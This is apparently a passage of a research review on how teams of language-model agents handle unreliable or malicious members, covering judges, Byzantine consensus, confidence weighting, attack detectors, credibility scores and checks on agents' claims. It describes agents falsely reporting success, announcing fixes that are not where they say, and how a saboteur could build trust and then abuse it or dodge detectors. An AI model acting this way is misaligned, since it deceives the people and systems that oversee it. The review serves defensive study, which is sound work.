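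A simpler approach is to hide the vote count from the judge. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, tried something close to this with 2,450 medical questions and five agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model. In one arrangement, a judge read the agents' answers from before and after a discussion. In another, it read a pool of their evidence with no names, vote counts or explicit links between evidence and answers. On questions where the most common first answer was wrong but some agent had the right one, the judge chose the popular wrong answer 73% of the time when it read the answers and 60% of the time when it read the anonymous evidence. Hiding the count may have helped, though the arrangements differed in other ways too, and the judge still chose the popular wrong answer in most of these cases. An argument that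 misled several agents is likely to mislead the judge too.

### How well it works

Yang and colleagues tested AgentAuditor in five existing multi-agent systems, usually with three agents and three rounds of interaction. The agents ran on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are small and now old. The questions came from GSM8K, MMLU and two sets of competition maths problems, MATH and AMC. AgentAuditor scored an average of 3.2 points higher than a majority vote and 1.9 points higher than the judge across the systems and question sets.

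They then separated the questions that the majority got right from those that only a minority got right. The table shows the percentage of questions each method answered correctly and the average number of tokens (word fragments) it read and wrote per question.

| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, minority right | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
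| Majority vote | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | – |
| Judge | 89.60 | 6.70 | 83.33 | 72.73 | 1,762 |
| Solver | 76.87 | 34.65 | 75.00 | 3.64 | 2,046 |
| AgentAuditor | 97.28 | 65.35 | 91.67 | 81.82 | 973 |

The researchers sorted the questions by whether the majority or a minority was right, which determined the vote's scores in advance, so any method that sometimes sides with a minority will beat the vote on the minority-right questions. AgentAuditor's results across both groups are more impressive, and are good evidence that it did not simply learn to disagree with the majority. On GSM8K, it chose the right answer for about two-thirds of the minority-right questions and a wrong answer for under 3% of the majority-right ones. At those rates, it outperforms the vote overall as long as there is at least one minority-right question for every 24 majority-right ones.

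The judge's 6.70% on GSM8K is probably a misprint. Yang and colleagues write that AgentAuditor leads the judge by roughly nine points on both question sets. That is true on AMC, but on GSM8K the printed figures give a lead of nearly 59 points. The printed figure also fits badly with their main results, in which the judge beats the vote on GSM8K in all five systems. If the judge chose the right answer on only 6.7% of questions where the minority was right, and a wrong answer on 10.4% of questions where the majority was right, it could beat the vote only if the first kind of question were more than one and a half times as common as the second. A score of 56.70% would fit the text. If that is the true figure, AgentAuditor still beats the judge on GSM8K, but by nearly nine points instead of 59.

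Yang and colleagues do not give the number of questions in each column, but the percentages suggest some possible sizes. On AMC, the three majority-right scores below 100 exactly match 11, 10 and 9 correct answers out of 12. A multiple of 12 would also fit, but if there were only 12 questions, each was worth more than eight percentage points. On GSM8K, the minority-right scores of the solver and AgentAuditor fit a group of 101 or 127 questions, among other sizes, but the judge's printed 6.70% fits neither 101 nor 127.

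Most of AgentAuditor's advantage over the judge seems to come from its training cases rather than the tree. Yang and colleagues also trained a version of the auditor on ordinary preference pairs. In the four systems where they report both versions, that version beat the judge by about 0.8 points on average on GSM8K and AMC, while the version trained on cases where the majority was wrong beat it by 2.5. An ordinary judge might also improve if trained on those cases, and comparing that judge with AgentAuditor would show more clearly what the tree adds.

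The token saving is easier to attribute to the tree, because the auditor reads short packets instead of whole answers. But if a language model splits the answers into steps, the count of 973 tokens must exclude that work, because AgentAuditor wrote only 105 tokens per question, too few to restate three agents' reasoning.

The gains were smallest with the strongest model. On GSM8K, AgentAuditor raised the accuracy of teams using the 3-billion-parameter Llama by 3.3 to 4.1 points, but that of teams using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen by only 0.4 to 0.7 points. This is partly because the Qwen teams already got 92–94% right by voting, which left little room to improve. But AgentAuditor also removed a smaller share of their errors, 7–9% compared with 10–15% for the Llama teams. It is still unclear whether it would help teams of current frontier models.

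### Related tests on other models

He and colleagues call AgentAuditor the closest work to their own but do not run it. Ji and colleagues cite the idea of auditing a reasoning tree but test a judge that ranks complete answers. Neither study replicates AgentAuditor, but both are informative about the alternatives.

He et al. gave the full debate logs to a GPT-4o judge. It overruled the majority correctly 70 times and wrongly 94 times, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The judge was about 2.2 times as likely to overrule a wrong majority as a right one, but it needed to be 2.9 times as likely to avoid lowering accuracy.

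A small classifier built from decision trees did better. It uses 22 features of a debate, such as how often agents changed sides, how much they endorsed each other's reasoning, and whether the dissenter kept making new arguments. It overruled the majority only 48 times and was right 39 times, a gain of 1.7 points. GPT-4o supplies eight of the features by scoring the arguments, but the gain was still 1.4 points without them. The true gain may be smaller, because He and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each question set using the same predictions they then scored. With one cut-off for all six sets, the gain was at most 1.1 points.

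Ji and colleagues got a much better result from a judge. They stored 81,390 sets of eight independently written answers to 16,278 questions so they could apply different selection rules to the same answers. A majority vote got 63.8% right. Choosing the judge's top-ranked answer got 69.0%, and combining the ranking with the vote got almost 71%.

To combine the answers, the researchers give each one a weight of $(8-i)^t$, where $i$ is the number of answers ranked above it. With $t=0$ all the weights are equal, which is an ordinary vote. With $t=2$ they run 64, 49, 36 and so on down to 1. Two right answers can then outvote six matching wrong ones, but only if the judge ranks both of them highly. If they come first and second, their combined weight is 113, against 91 for the other six. The best results came with $t$ between 2 and 4.

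Following the judge's first choice gave worse results than voting where the vote was already reliable. When more than five-eighths, but not all, of the model's answers to a question were right, it scored 3.2 points lower than voting. When fewer than one in eight were right, it scored 6.0 points higher. In a separate test, the same judge's rankings were worse than chance when right answers were rarest. It could still beat voting on such questions because a vote almost never succeeds there, and even a poor judge will sometimes put a right answer first.

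It is also doubtful how much the judge audits the reasoning. Ji and colleagues had it rank answers from 713 sets where the right answers were outnumbered. It placed a right answer above a wrong one 65% of the time without seeing the reasoning and 68% of the time with it. The judge seems to have relied mostly on its own opinion of which answer was correct. But when the researchers attached the wrong reasoning to each answer, the figure fell to 48%, about the same as guessing, so a bad argument can still mislead the judge.

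Several differences between the studies could explain why one judge helped and the other did not. Ji and colleagues used a newer model, and their judge compared answers written independently, while GPT-4o read debates in which the agents had already influenced one another. The questions also differed. Ji and colleagues' results varied a good deal with the task and with the model that wrote the answers, so a developer would need to test a judge on the team whose answers it will evaluate.

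Merging the reasoning does not by itself eliminate vote-counting. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) also combines the steps of several models' answers into a graph, but it chooses the line of reasoning with the widest support across the answers. In one legal question, the dispute was over a single point that the statute settled. The graph included the minority's correct argument, and more of the answers contained its key step, but the method chose the majority's line of reasoning because it had more support elsewhere.

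*The Consensus Trap* (2026) tests a method in which agents take turns extending a single line of reasoning, so an agent in the minority can correct a mistake before the others build on it. When most agents had instructions to favour the same wrong answer, this method was substantially more accurate than voting on finished answers.

### When no agent is right

Choosing among the agents' answers cannot help when all of them are wrong, which is common. In He and colleagues' debates, the vote was wrong on 25.7% of the questions, and a perfect auditor could have corrected only 10 of those 25.7 percentage points. In about three out of five of the vote's errors, no agent had given the right answer. On Ji and colleagues' medical questions, that share was roughly three in four, even with five agents answering each question.

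A better auditor may not help in these cases. In *DeepFact* (2026), agents checked factual claims, and each then chose between its own findings and another agent's. The audited verdicts were more accurate than those of the agent under audit, but it made little difference whether a stronger agent audited a weaker one or the reverse. The researchers concluded that the available evidence limited the audits more than the auditors' judgement did.

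## How can a group discount or isolate an unreliable agent?

A group can give an unreliable agent's answers less weight or ignore the agent entirely. Either way, the group must first identify the unreliable agent, often with little evidence beyond what the agents tell each other.

### Agreement despite a liar

In 1982, Lamport, Shostak and Pease described an early version of this problem in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. Generals camped around an enemy city can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, who tell each other what they heard. Some generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors, and a traitor may tell different people different things. The loyal lieutenants must all carry out the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he gave.

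Three generals cannot guarantee agreement if one is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal, so Lieutenant 1 must obey and attack. Since Lieutenant 1 cannot tell the two cases apart, he must attack in both. But if the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 is in the same position with the orders reversed. By the same reasoning he must retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

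Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant relays it to the other two, and each follows the majority of the three versions he has. If the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 3 lies, the other two lieutenants each have two true copies and one false one. If the commander is the traitor and sends "attack", "attack" and "retreat", the lieutenants relay these honestly, so they all have the same three versions and attack.

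In general, a group needs at least $3f+1$ members to cope with $f$ traitors. With more than one traitor, the lieutenants also have to pass on one another's reports, and the number of messages grows quickly. Coping with one traitor among four generals takes 9 messages, two among seven takes 156, and three among ten takes 3,609.

The bound applies only if a traitor can misreport what someone else said. Lamport and colleagues show that the problem is solvable for any number of traitors if messages carry signatures that nobody can forge. If a commander signs two conflicting orders, the lieutenants can identify him as a traitor once they compare the orders. For AI agents, a shared log that everyone can read and nobody can alter has a similar effect, because a faulty agent can no longer tell its peers different things.

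These methods help agents agree, but the agents can still agree on something false. Lamport and colleagues also want to stop a few traitors from talking the others into a bad plan, but they don't try to define a bad plan. A general counts as loyal if he follows the procedure, even if he is mistaken about the enemy. If the researcher in the bus example used this procedure to share its misread figure of 4.2 million, every agent that followed the procedure would be certain to receive that figure.

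Language models may not follow the procedure. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents running on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, tried to agree on a number in which none of them had a stake. Even with no faulty agent, larger groups agreed more slowly and less reliably, and warning the agents that one of them might be faulty made agreement harder. Adding one faulty agent made agreement collapse. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) also reports failures in groups large enough to satisfy the $3f+1$ bound. Developers could avoid part of the problem by having ordinary code relay and count the messages, so that the models supply only the answers.

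### Weighting agents by confidence

In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) give more weight to the votes of the most confident agents. Their method, CP-WBFT (confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance), estimates confidence in two ways.

The simpler way to get an agent's confidence is to write a prompt that asks for a number between 0 and 1 with the answer and explains what each range means.

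The other way is to read the model's internal activity as it writes the answer. For each token, every layer of the model produces a list of about 4,096 numbers. CP-WBFT averages the lists from one chosen layer over the whole answer and compresses the result to 256 numbers. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, turns these into a probability. Zheng and colleagues trained it on answers they had already marked right or wrong, so "confidence" here means the estimated probability that the answer is right. On test questions, it correctly classified 84–85% of maths answers and 93–95% of answers to a safety test.

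Each agent then compares its confidence with its neighbours' and adopts the answer of a more confident neighbour. Finally, the group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters matters only in a tie. In one example, two agents answer 1 with confidence 0.40 and 0.60, and a third answers 2 with confidence 0.80. Answer 2 wins by 0.80 to 0.50. If the program had added the confidence scores for each answer instead of averaging them, answer 1 would have won by 1.00 to 0.80.

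Averaging lets one good agent overrule several unsure ones, but it does the same for a bad agent. If six agents give the right answer with confidence 0.95 and one gives a wrong answer with confidence 0.99, the wrong answer has the higher average and wins. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) makes the related criticism that CP-WBFT implicitly trusts faulty agents to report their confidence honestly, and proposes that the recipient of a message estimate the confidence instead. The internal probe would be harder for an agent to fool with words, but it needs access to the model's internals, which would probably be unavailable for another company's agent.

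Zheng and colleagues tested groups of seven agents in which six were "Byzantine", a fault rate of 85.7%. Here "Byzantine" meant only that an agent ran on a weaker model than the good agent, not that it was a traitor in Lamport's sense. When the researchers asked for confidence, the weaker model was GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger one was GPT-4o mini. When they used the internal probe, the weaker model was Llama 3 8B and the stronger one was Llama 3.1 8B. Each test had ten questions, which the researchers picked because stronger models did well on them and weaker ones did badly. The table shows the percentage of agents with the right answer before and after the exchange.

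| Network shape | Internal probe, maths and safety | Asking, maths | Asking, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked to everyone | 14 → 100 | 70 → 90 | 26 → 30 |
| Star, good agent in the centre | 14 → 100 | 61 → 100 | 21 → 43 |
| Random links | 14 → 57 | 64 → 91 | 24 → 23 |
| Layers | 14 → 57 | 66 → 79 | 30 → 36 |
| Tree | 14 → 57 | 59 → 73 | 20 → 9 |
| Chain | 14 → 43 | 70 → 81 | 31 → 31 |
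| Star, good agent at the edge | 14 → 29 | 67 → 69 | 17 → 4 |

With the internal probe, the group's final choice was right on every question in every network. The figures are exactly what one would get if the good agent was always right, the other six were always wrong, and only the good agent's direct neighbours copied it. In a chain, for example, a good agent with a neighbour on each side makes three right agents out of seven, or 43%. So the probe could distinguish a better model from a worse one on a few hand-picked questions, which is weak evidence about agents that try to deceive. Tolerating six such agents also doesn't beat the $3f+1$ bound, because that bound has to hold whatever a traitor does.

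Asking worked on the maths questions, but on the safety questions the group's final choice was right only 20–40% of the time. In three of the networks, fewer agents were right after the exchange than before. Agents switch only to more confident neighbours, so the wrong agents must sometimes have been more confident than the right ones.

### Spotting a bad agent from the pattern of messages

A program can also look for bad agents by examining what each one writes and which agents it communicates with. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this after every round of a conversation. It makes an embedding of everything each agent has written so far, and another of the messages on each link. A graph neural network then repeatedly updates each agent's embedding using those of the agents it is linked to, and calculates the probability that the agent is under an attacker's control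 or has picked up the attacker's message. If the program flags an agent, it cuts the agent's outgoing links, so the agent can still read messages but can't send them to the others.

The network learns from labelled attacks. The researchers created the attackers with hostile instructions, malicious content from tools and false memories, so they knew which agents to label. All the training conversations came from teams running on GPT-4o mini.

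Wang, Zhang and colleagues measure the share of agents that behave maliciously or answer wrongly, even by honest mistake. In a star-shaped team of DeepSeek-V3 agents answering common-sense questions, this share began at 25%. After three rounds, it was 74% without G-Safeguard and 29% with it. Across five models, G-Safeguard lowered the share on these questions by an average of 18 percentage points in chains and trees, and by 25 in stars and random networks. A version trained on teams of eight also worked on much larger teams. With 65 agents, the share after three rounds was 12% with G-Safeguard and 51% without it.

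G-Safeguard also made some teams worse. When Claude 3.5 Haiku agents faced tool attacks, the share of bad agents was higher with G-Safeguard than without it in all four network shapes (25% against 17% in the star). Perhaps Haiku's responses to these attacks differed too much from the GPT-4o mini conversations in the training data. Developers have no labelled examples of a new kind of attack, so this sort of failure could be hard to notice in advance.

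Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that G-Safeguard recognised attackers in Camel teams with more than 80% accuracy. If that figure counts every agent, it may overstate how well G-Safeguard finds attackers, because a program that never flagged anybody would be 87.5% accurate in a team of eight with one attacker. G-Safeguard also can't flag an attacker until it has read the attacker's messages, and by then other agents may have adopted what those messages say.

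Zhou, Wang and Yang (2025), in *GUARDIAN*, do without labelled attacks. Their program builds a time-ordered graph of the conversation, with a new dot for each agent in every round. It compresses this graph into a much smaller set of numbers, then tries to reconstruct the original messages and links. A compressed version keeps the common patterns and loses the unusual details, so the program reconstructs an unusual message badly. If $x_i$ is the embedding of agent $i$'s message and $\hat{x}_i$ is the reconstruction, the size of the error is

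$$\lVert x_i-\hat{x}_i\rVert^2.$$

GUARDIAN combines this error with a similar one for the agent's links and drops the agent with the highest combined score before the next round. It keeps training on the remaining agents during the conversation.

In one example, four agents disagreed about a maths problem. GUARDIAN removed an agent instructed to mislead the others, then one that had made an honest mistake. The remaining two agreed on the right answer.

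With four GPT-3.5 Turbo agents, GUARDIAN's detection rate was 92–95% when the agents checked claims against evidence from Wikipedia, 77–86% on competition maths, 71–84% on MMLU, and 67–72% on biographies of computer scientists. Zhou and colleagues score each round one if the agent GUARDIAN picked out was faulty and zero if it wasn't, and they give early rounds more weight. The shortfall from 100% is therefore roughly the share of wrong picks, which was about three in ten on biographies.

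With GPT-4o agents, one of them an attacker, GUARDIAN scored 81.5% on MMLU, compared with 70.2% for an ordinary debate. But DyLAN, an older method that selects agents during the run and stops once they agree, scored 80.1% without any attack detector. Each run had 100 questions, so DyLAN and GUARDIAN differed by only one or two answers. The Challenger and Inspector, which recovered much of the lost performance on Huang and colleagues' Python problems, scored 45.2% and 38.6%, far below a debate with no auditor. These figures come from a competitor, but they give good reason to doubt that the Python results carry over to other tasks.

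GUARDIAN looks for agents that differ from the others, but such an agent isn't necessarily wrong. In He and colleagues' debates, the lone dissenter was right about a quarter of the time, so always dropping the dissenter would often remove the only right answer.

### Keeping score

An agent's past work is another guide to its reliability. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give every agent a score that carries over from one question to the next. It starts at 0.5 and can range from 0 to 1. The system combines the agents' answers, giving more weight to those with higher scores. A judge then rates the team's answer with a reward $r$ between −1 and 1, and the system estimates each agent's contribution to it, $c$. The new score is

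$$\text{new score}=\text{old score}\times(1+\eta\,c\,r),$$

where $\eta$ controls how fast the scores change.

Suppose $\eta$ is 0.3 and three new agents, A, B and C, each start with a score of 0.5. They get a question wrong, so $r=-1$. A contributed 0.6 to the answer, B 0.3 and C 0.1. A's score falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.18) = 0.41, B's to 0.455 and C's to 0.485. On the next question, C contributes 0.6 to a right answer, B 0.3 and A 0.1. C's score rises to 0.57, B's to 0.50 and A's to 0.42. A and B together can still outweigh C, so it takes more than two questions to discount an unreliable pair.

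In the main experiments, three of the five agents planted subtle errors, so a plain vote would tend to favour their answers. The agents ran on small models, and with one of these, Qwen2.5 7B, the scores raised accuracy on GSM8K from 65% to 75.5%. Ebrahimi and colleagues claim gains for every model on every benchmark, but their results include a Mistral team that lost seven points on open-ended research questions.

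The honest minority could win because the judge, GPT-4o mini, was not part of the team. It was also stronger than any of the agents. The scores are worthless if a judge cannot tell good answers from bad ones. If it can, a developer might prefer to have it check every answer directly. Scores make more sense when somebody finds out the right answer later or can check only a sample of the answers.

New agents are hard to judge because they have no record. An agent whose score has dropped to 0.3 can leave, rejoin under another name and start again at 0.5. Starting newcomers near zero would remove the benefit of rejoining, but honest newcomers would then have almost no influence. Their scores would also rise slowly, because the update depends on how much they contribute.

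An agent can also earn trust in order to abuse it. If five agents contribute equally and $\eta$ is 0.3, each right answer raises their scores by 6%, so an agent can go from 0.5 to the maximum in 12 questions. If it then causes a wrong answer and gets 60% of the blame, its score drops only to 0.82. After three such answers, its score is 0.55, still higher than an honest newcomer's. The rule also doesn't account for how much is at stake, so the agent could be accurate about bus stops and lie only about the subsidy.

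Scores may also reward agreement with the majority. If the judge accepts a popular wrong answer, the agents behind it gain credibility, while a dissenter who was right gains little or nothing. The next time they disagree, the dissenter has even less influence.

One of the ways Ebrahimi and colleagues measure contribution seems to make this worse, at least as printed. It uses the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average change in the reward when an agent joins the others, taken over every order in which they could join. Suppose three agents vote, and A and B are wrong while C is right. Let a right answer earn 1, a wrong one −1, and a tie or an empty team 0. The Shapley values are then −5/6 for A and for B, and +2/3 for C. The team's answer is wrong, so $r=-1$. A negative contribution times a negative reward is positive, so the scores of A and B rise from 0.5 to 0.625, while C's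 falls to 0.4. Ebrahimi and colleagues report that their scores did identify the saboteurs, so their program presumably handles the signs differently.

A reliable record of what each agent did makes it easier to assign blame. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) use cryptography to record every action so that no agent can later deny it. An auditor checks the record for broken rules, and a language model reads it for attacks that stay within the rules. In tests with gpt-6.1-sol and Qwen3.8-27B, the auditor detected 98% of attacks and blamed the right agent. Agents with good reputations get no special treatment, which helps against an agent that turns malicious after working honestly for a while. But the researchers assume that malicious agents do not work together.

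### Do agents learn whom to trust?

Agents that remember earlier tasks can form their own view of their teammates without a formal score. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured this by making agents pay to check each other's work.

In her game, four agents need a four-part password to escape from a room. Each agent solves one arithmetic puzzle and can see who has endorsed the answers to the other puzzles, but not the answers themselves. In each round, an agent can pass, spend one of its four coins to check a puzzle, or volunteer a password. The right password frees everyone still alive, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game kills an agent at random. Agents who escape keep their remaining coins as their score.

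Agents A, B and C ran on the model under test. The fourth, D, followed a script that made it right or wrong in particular games. Chen compared each model with a version of itself that forgot everything between games. For games where D was right, the table shows the number of checks per game and how many were of D's puzzle.

| Model | No memory | D always right | After D fails in game 1 | Share of checks on D: no memory → after the failure |
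|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7% → 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3% → 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24% → 25% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26% → 22% |

When D was always right, the four more capable models cut their checking by roughly 60–85%. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. (GPT-5.4 mini checked somewhat less, though Chen is inconsistent about whether the drop is statistically significant.)

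Without memory, GPT-5.1 made only about 0.2 checks of D per game, so D can account for at most 0.2 of the 2.4 checks it stopped making. The rest were checks of the other two agents, which ran on the same model. GPT-5.1 therefore mostly learned to trust the team, although Chen describes the drop as trust in a reliable partner.

D's failure in the first game led GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to single it out for checks in later games. They never saw D's wrong answer and had to infer it from conflicting endorsements or a volunteer's death. Opus checked more after the failure but spread its checks over the whole team. On average, Sonnet checked as much as it did when D had never failed.

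Agent D did well in three games, then failed in games 4 and 5 and lost the trust it had built. Opus increased its checks from 1.3 to 2.5 per game, and Sonnet from 2.2 to 2.9.

Trust took longer to recover than to build, and its recovery depended on when the failures occurred. When D failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet directed 57% of its checks at D in the games where D was right. When D failed in games 1 and 5, it directed 24% at D, even though the last failure was more recent. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. A saboteur could exploit this by spacing out its errors. The credibility formula doesn't have this weakness, since multiplying by the same factors in a different order gives the same score, as long as the score stays below its maximum.

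GPT-5.1 scored best and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored worst under all six of D's scripts. In the scripts where D sometimes failed, Flash made three times as many checks as GPT-5.1 but survived 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1. Rounds in which nobody volunteered caused 99% of Flash's deaths.

Chen concludes that requiring agents to check each other as much as possible is not a safety policy. That conclusion is reasonable where delay is harmful, but the ranking depends on the rules of this game. The puzzles were simple arithmetic, D was wrong in at most three games of a run, and Chen ran each script only five or ten times per model. A wrong password killed only the agent that volunteered it. If it had killed the whole team, more checking might have been worth the delay.

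## What can be checked without taking any agent's word?

When an agent tells a customer that it has issued a refund, the message is only a claim. The payments database is separate evidence, because claiming to have issued a refund doesn't add one to the database.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' claims with the databases they worked on in 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A program judged each run by comparing the final state of the system with the state the task required. The agent claimed success in 616 (36%) of the 1,730 runs that failed. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that the action must have worked instead of checking. Older coding agents that filed an explicit status report reported success in 76% of their failed runs.

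Asking another model to read the transcript didn't help much. Given one false success and one real one, the best of five judges rated the false one more suspicious 64% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A simple classifier based on word frequencies picked the false one about 83% of the time.

Advani also reports that the classifier found 72% of the false successes by flagging a tenth of the runs, while the best judge found 13%. This comparison puts the judge at a disadvantage because nearly half the runs in its test were false successes, against about 7% in the classifier's. Even a perfect judge could have found only about 21% of them by flagging a tenth of the runs. Neither method checks the database, where a missing refund would be obvious.

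### What each kind of check establishes

The table below starts with checks on the form of an output and ends with proofs that cover every possible input. Most of the examples come from the bus case, in which the researcher wrote 4.2 million journeys instead of 2.4 million.

| Check | What a pass establishes | An error it catches | An error it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema check | The output has the required fields and types | "Several million" where the tool needs a number | 4.2 million instead of 2.4 million |
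| Running tests | The code gives the expected results on the tested inputs | A function that divides journeys by pounds | A crash on a route with no journeys, if no test includes one |
| Inspecting the state | The claimed effect exists | A refund that the agent announced but never issued | A refund that the agent issued without checking who the customer was |
| Consulting a source | The claim matches the document | The swapped digits | A wrong figure in the operator's annual report |
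| Re-running a computation | The same inputs and method give the same result | A slip in dividing £12 million by the number of journeys | £2.86 a journey, which follows correctly from 4.2 million |
| Formal proof | The program meets its specification for every input covered | A rounding error at a value nobody tested | A specification with the wrong subsidy limit |

A schema is a machine-readable description of the inputs a tool accepts. Schema checks catch little, but they take almost no time. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a system that screens tool calls in six layers, starting with a schema check. The one layer that needs a language model takes 358 milliseconds, while the other five take about 11 microseconds in total.

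Inspecting the final state can miss misconduct along the way. Advani cites a 2026 study by Cao, Driouich and Thomas, who looked at runs that a customer-service benchmark had counted as successes. Between 27% and 78% of them broke a procedure, for example by skipping a required policy check. (Cao and colleagues relied partly on language models to judge the steps, so their figures are only as good as those judges.)

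A check further down the table isn't always more useful. A formal proof that the analyst's division code is correct wouldn't fix the recommendation, but a quick look at the annual report would. However, several agents that consult the same report would all repeat any mistake in it.

### Checking moves against rules

A program can also check an agent's action before it takes effect. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, using a puzzle where two agents sit on opposite sides of a table and sort objects into four bins. Each agent has only some of the clues, such as "the bear and the ball belong in the same row", and can reach only some of the bins. On its turn, an agent can move an object, share a clue or ask for one.

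The agent's model proposes four actions, and the program picks the first valid one. The program checks whether the agent can reach the object and the bin, whether a message repeats something the partner already knows, and whether a move fits everything the agent can deduce. It makes these deductions by combining clues. For example, if A and B belong in the same row, and so do B and C, then A and C must as well.

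The verifier raised the success rate of every model Peng and colleagues tested, usually by 10 to 40 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B agents that could both ask for and share clues solved 59% of 300 puzzles without the verifier and 89% with it. On puzzles with more objects than the agents had seen in training, the verifier raised their success rate from 31% to 76%.

Most of this gain came from the deductions. Checking only whether moves were physically possible raised the figure from 59% to 66%, and checking only the messages raised it to 65%. The deductions are also the hardest part to apply to other tasks, because someone has to write each task's rules as explicit constraints. This is easy for a puzzle and perhaps for an accounting system, but much harder for a report on whether to subsidise a bus.

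An external check can also let agents succeed by guessing. In one version of the game, the agents couldn't communicate, so they lacked some of the clues they needed. Llama 3 8B agents still solved 81% of the puzzles without the verifier and 98% with it. The game rejects wrong placements, so an agent could try one bin after another until the game accepted the object. Similarly, a coding agent that can run the tests as often as it likes could adjust its code until they pass without solving the general problem.

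### Ten fixes on a live platform

*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (Lei and Lei, 2026) checked whether announced software fixes were actually in the code. The October study covers AITRAP, a live platform on which 19 agents contribute to a shared tree of problems and solutions. A coordinating agent called azone_god receives bug reports, proposes changes to the platform's code, and tells all the other agents when a fix has passed the coordinator's own verification. The other agents may then drop their own precautions.

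Lei and Lei collected 179 announcements from 31 August to 12 October 2026. Of these, 28 claimed that a fix or test had passed, covering 18 distinct items. Eight items concerned the system's behaviour, which nobody can confirm by reading the source code. The other ten described a change to a particular file, and Lei and Lei applied three mechanical checks to each.

| Check | Claims that passed |
|---|---|
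| The file's last modification was no earlier than the announcement | 7 of 10 |
| The named file contains the protective code in the stated place | 6 of 10 |
| The announcement gives a file path and a keyword for the fix | 8 of 10 |

Only four claims passed all three checks, but two of the checks provide little evidence about whether a fix exists. The modification-time rule appears to be backwards. An agent that repairs a file, tests it and then announces the repair will have last modified the file before the announcement, so an honest claim fails unless somebody edits the file again later. The last check only tests whether the announcement has enough detail for someone else to look for the fix.

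Four claims failed the second check. In two of these cases, the protective code was in a different file from the one named in the announcement. In another, it was in a file with the right name but in a directory that the search did not cover. The fourth failure may be a mistake by Lei and Lei. They later found the code in the file named in the announcement, could not work out why they had failed the claim, and now call the verdict "not reproducible".

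Lei and Lei found the relevant code somewhere for all ten claims. Their abstract says that some fixes may not exist, but their detailed results include no clear example. They have stronger evidence that announcements can point to the wrong place. This could still matter a good deal, because a guard in the wrong file may protect nothing. They note that the source code alone can't show whether azone_god changed the wrong file or changed the right one but named the wrong one in the announcement.

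The ten claims are all the code claims in one platform's announcements, so they give no basis for estimating the pass rate elsewhere. Even if they were a random sample, a 60% pass rate would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%. With ten claims, changing one verdict moves the pass rate by ten percentage points.

Lei and Lei also disclose that the human author operates azone_god, so it is unclear how far these claims came from an AI agent. They did the checking themselves and never ran the code, so even the six confirmed fixes might not work.

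If another agent did the checking, its report would also need to be verified. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs.

### Running the model again

An agent might claim to have used an expensive model when it used a cheap one, or insert its own sentences into a model's answer. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) proposes detecting this by running the model again.

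A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt, the tokens before it and the settings. If the model chooses tokens at random, a number called the seed determines the choices. A validator with the same model, prompt, settings, seed, software and type of graphics processor should therefore get exactly the same text.

The validator can regenerate only the end of an answer. For a 792-token answer, it can give the model the prompt and the first 742 tokens, have it generate the last 50, and compare those with the original. In a test with Llama 3, generating the full answer took 32.1 seconds and regenerating the last 50 tokens took 2.6, about a twelfth of the time. Regenerating the last 400 took 19.9 seconds, so the time saved shrinks quickly as the validator checks more.

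The version that uses less compute also checks only those final 50 tokens. The validator takes the earlier text as given, so if an agent inserts a false sentence near the beginning and lets the model continue from there, the ending will still match.

Chong and colleagues therefore have several validators check segments at random. Suppose an answer has $k$ segments, of which $f$ contain tampering, and each of $q$ validators independently picks $r$ segments. The probability that at least one validator finds the tampering is

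$$1-\left(\frac{\binom{k-f}{r}}{\binom{k}{r}}\right)^q.$$

The fraction in brackets is the probability that one validator picks only clean segments. With 20 segments, two of them altered, a validator that checks one segment has a 90% chance of missing both. Ten such validators have a 65% chance of catching the tampering between them, or about 89% if each checks two segments. (Chong and colleagues confirmed these figures by simulating the random choices, not by running the model on altered text.)

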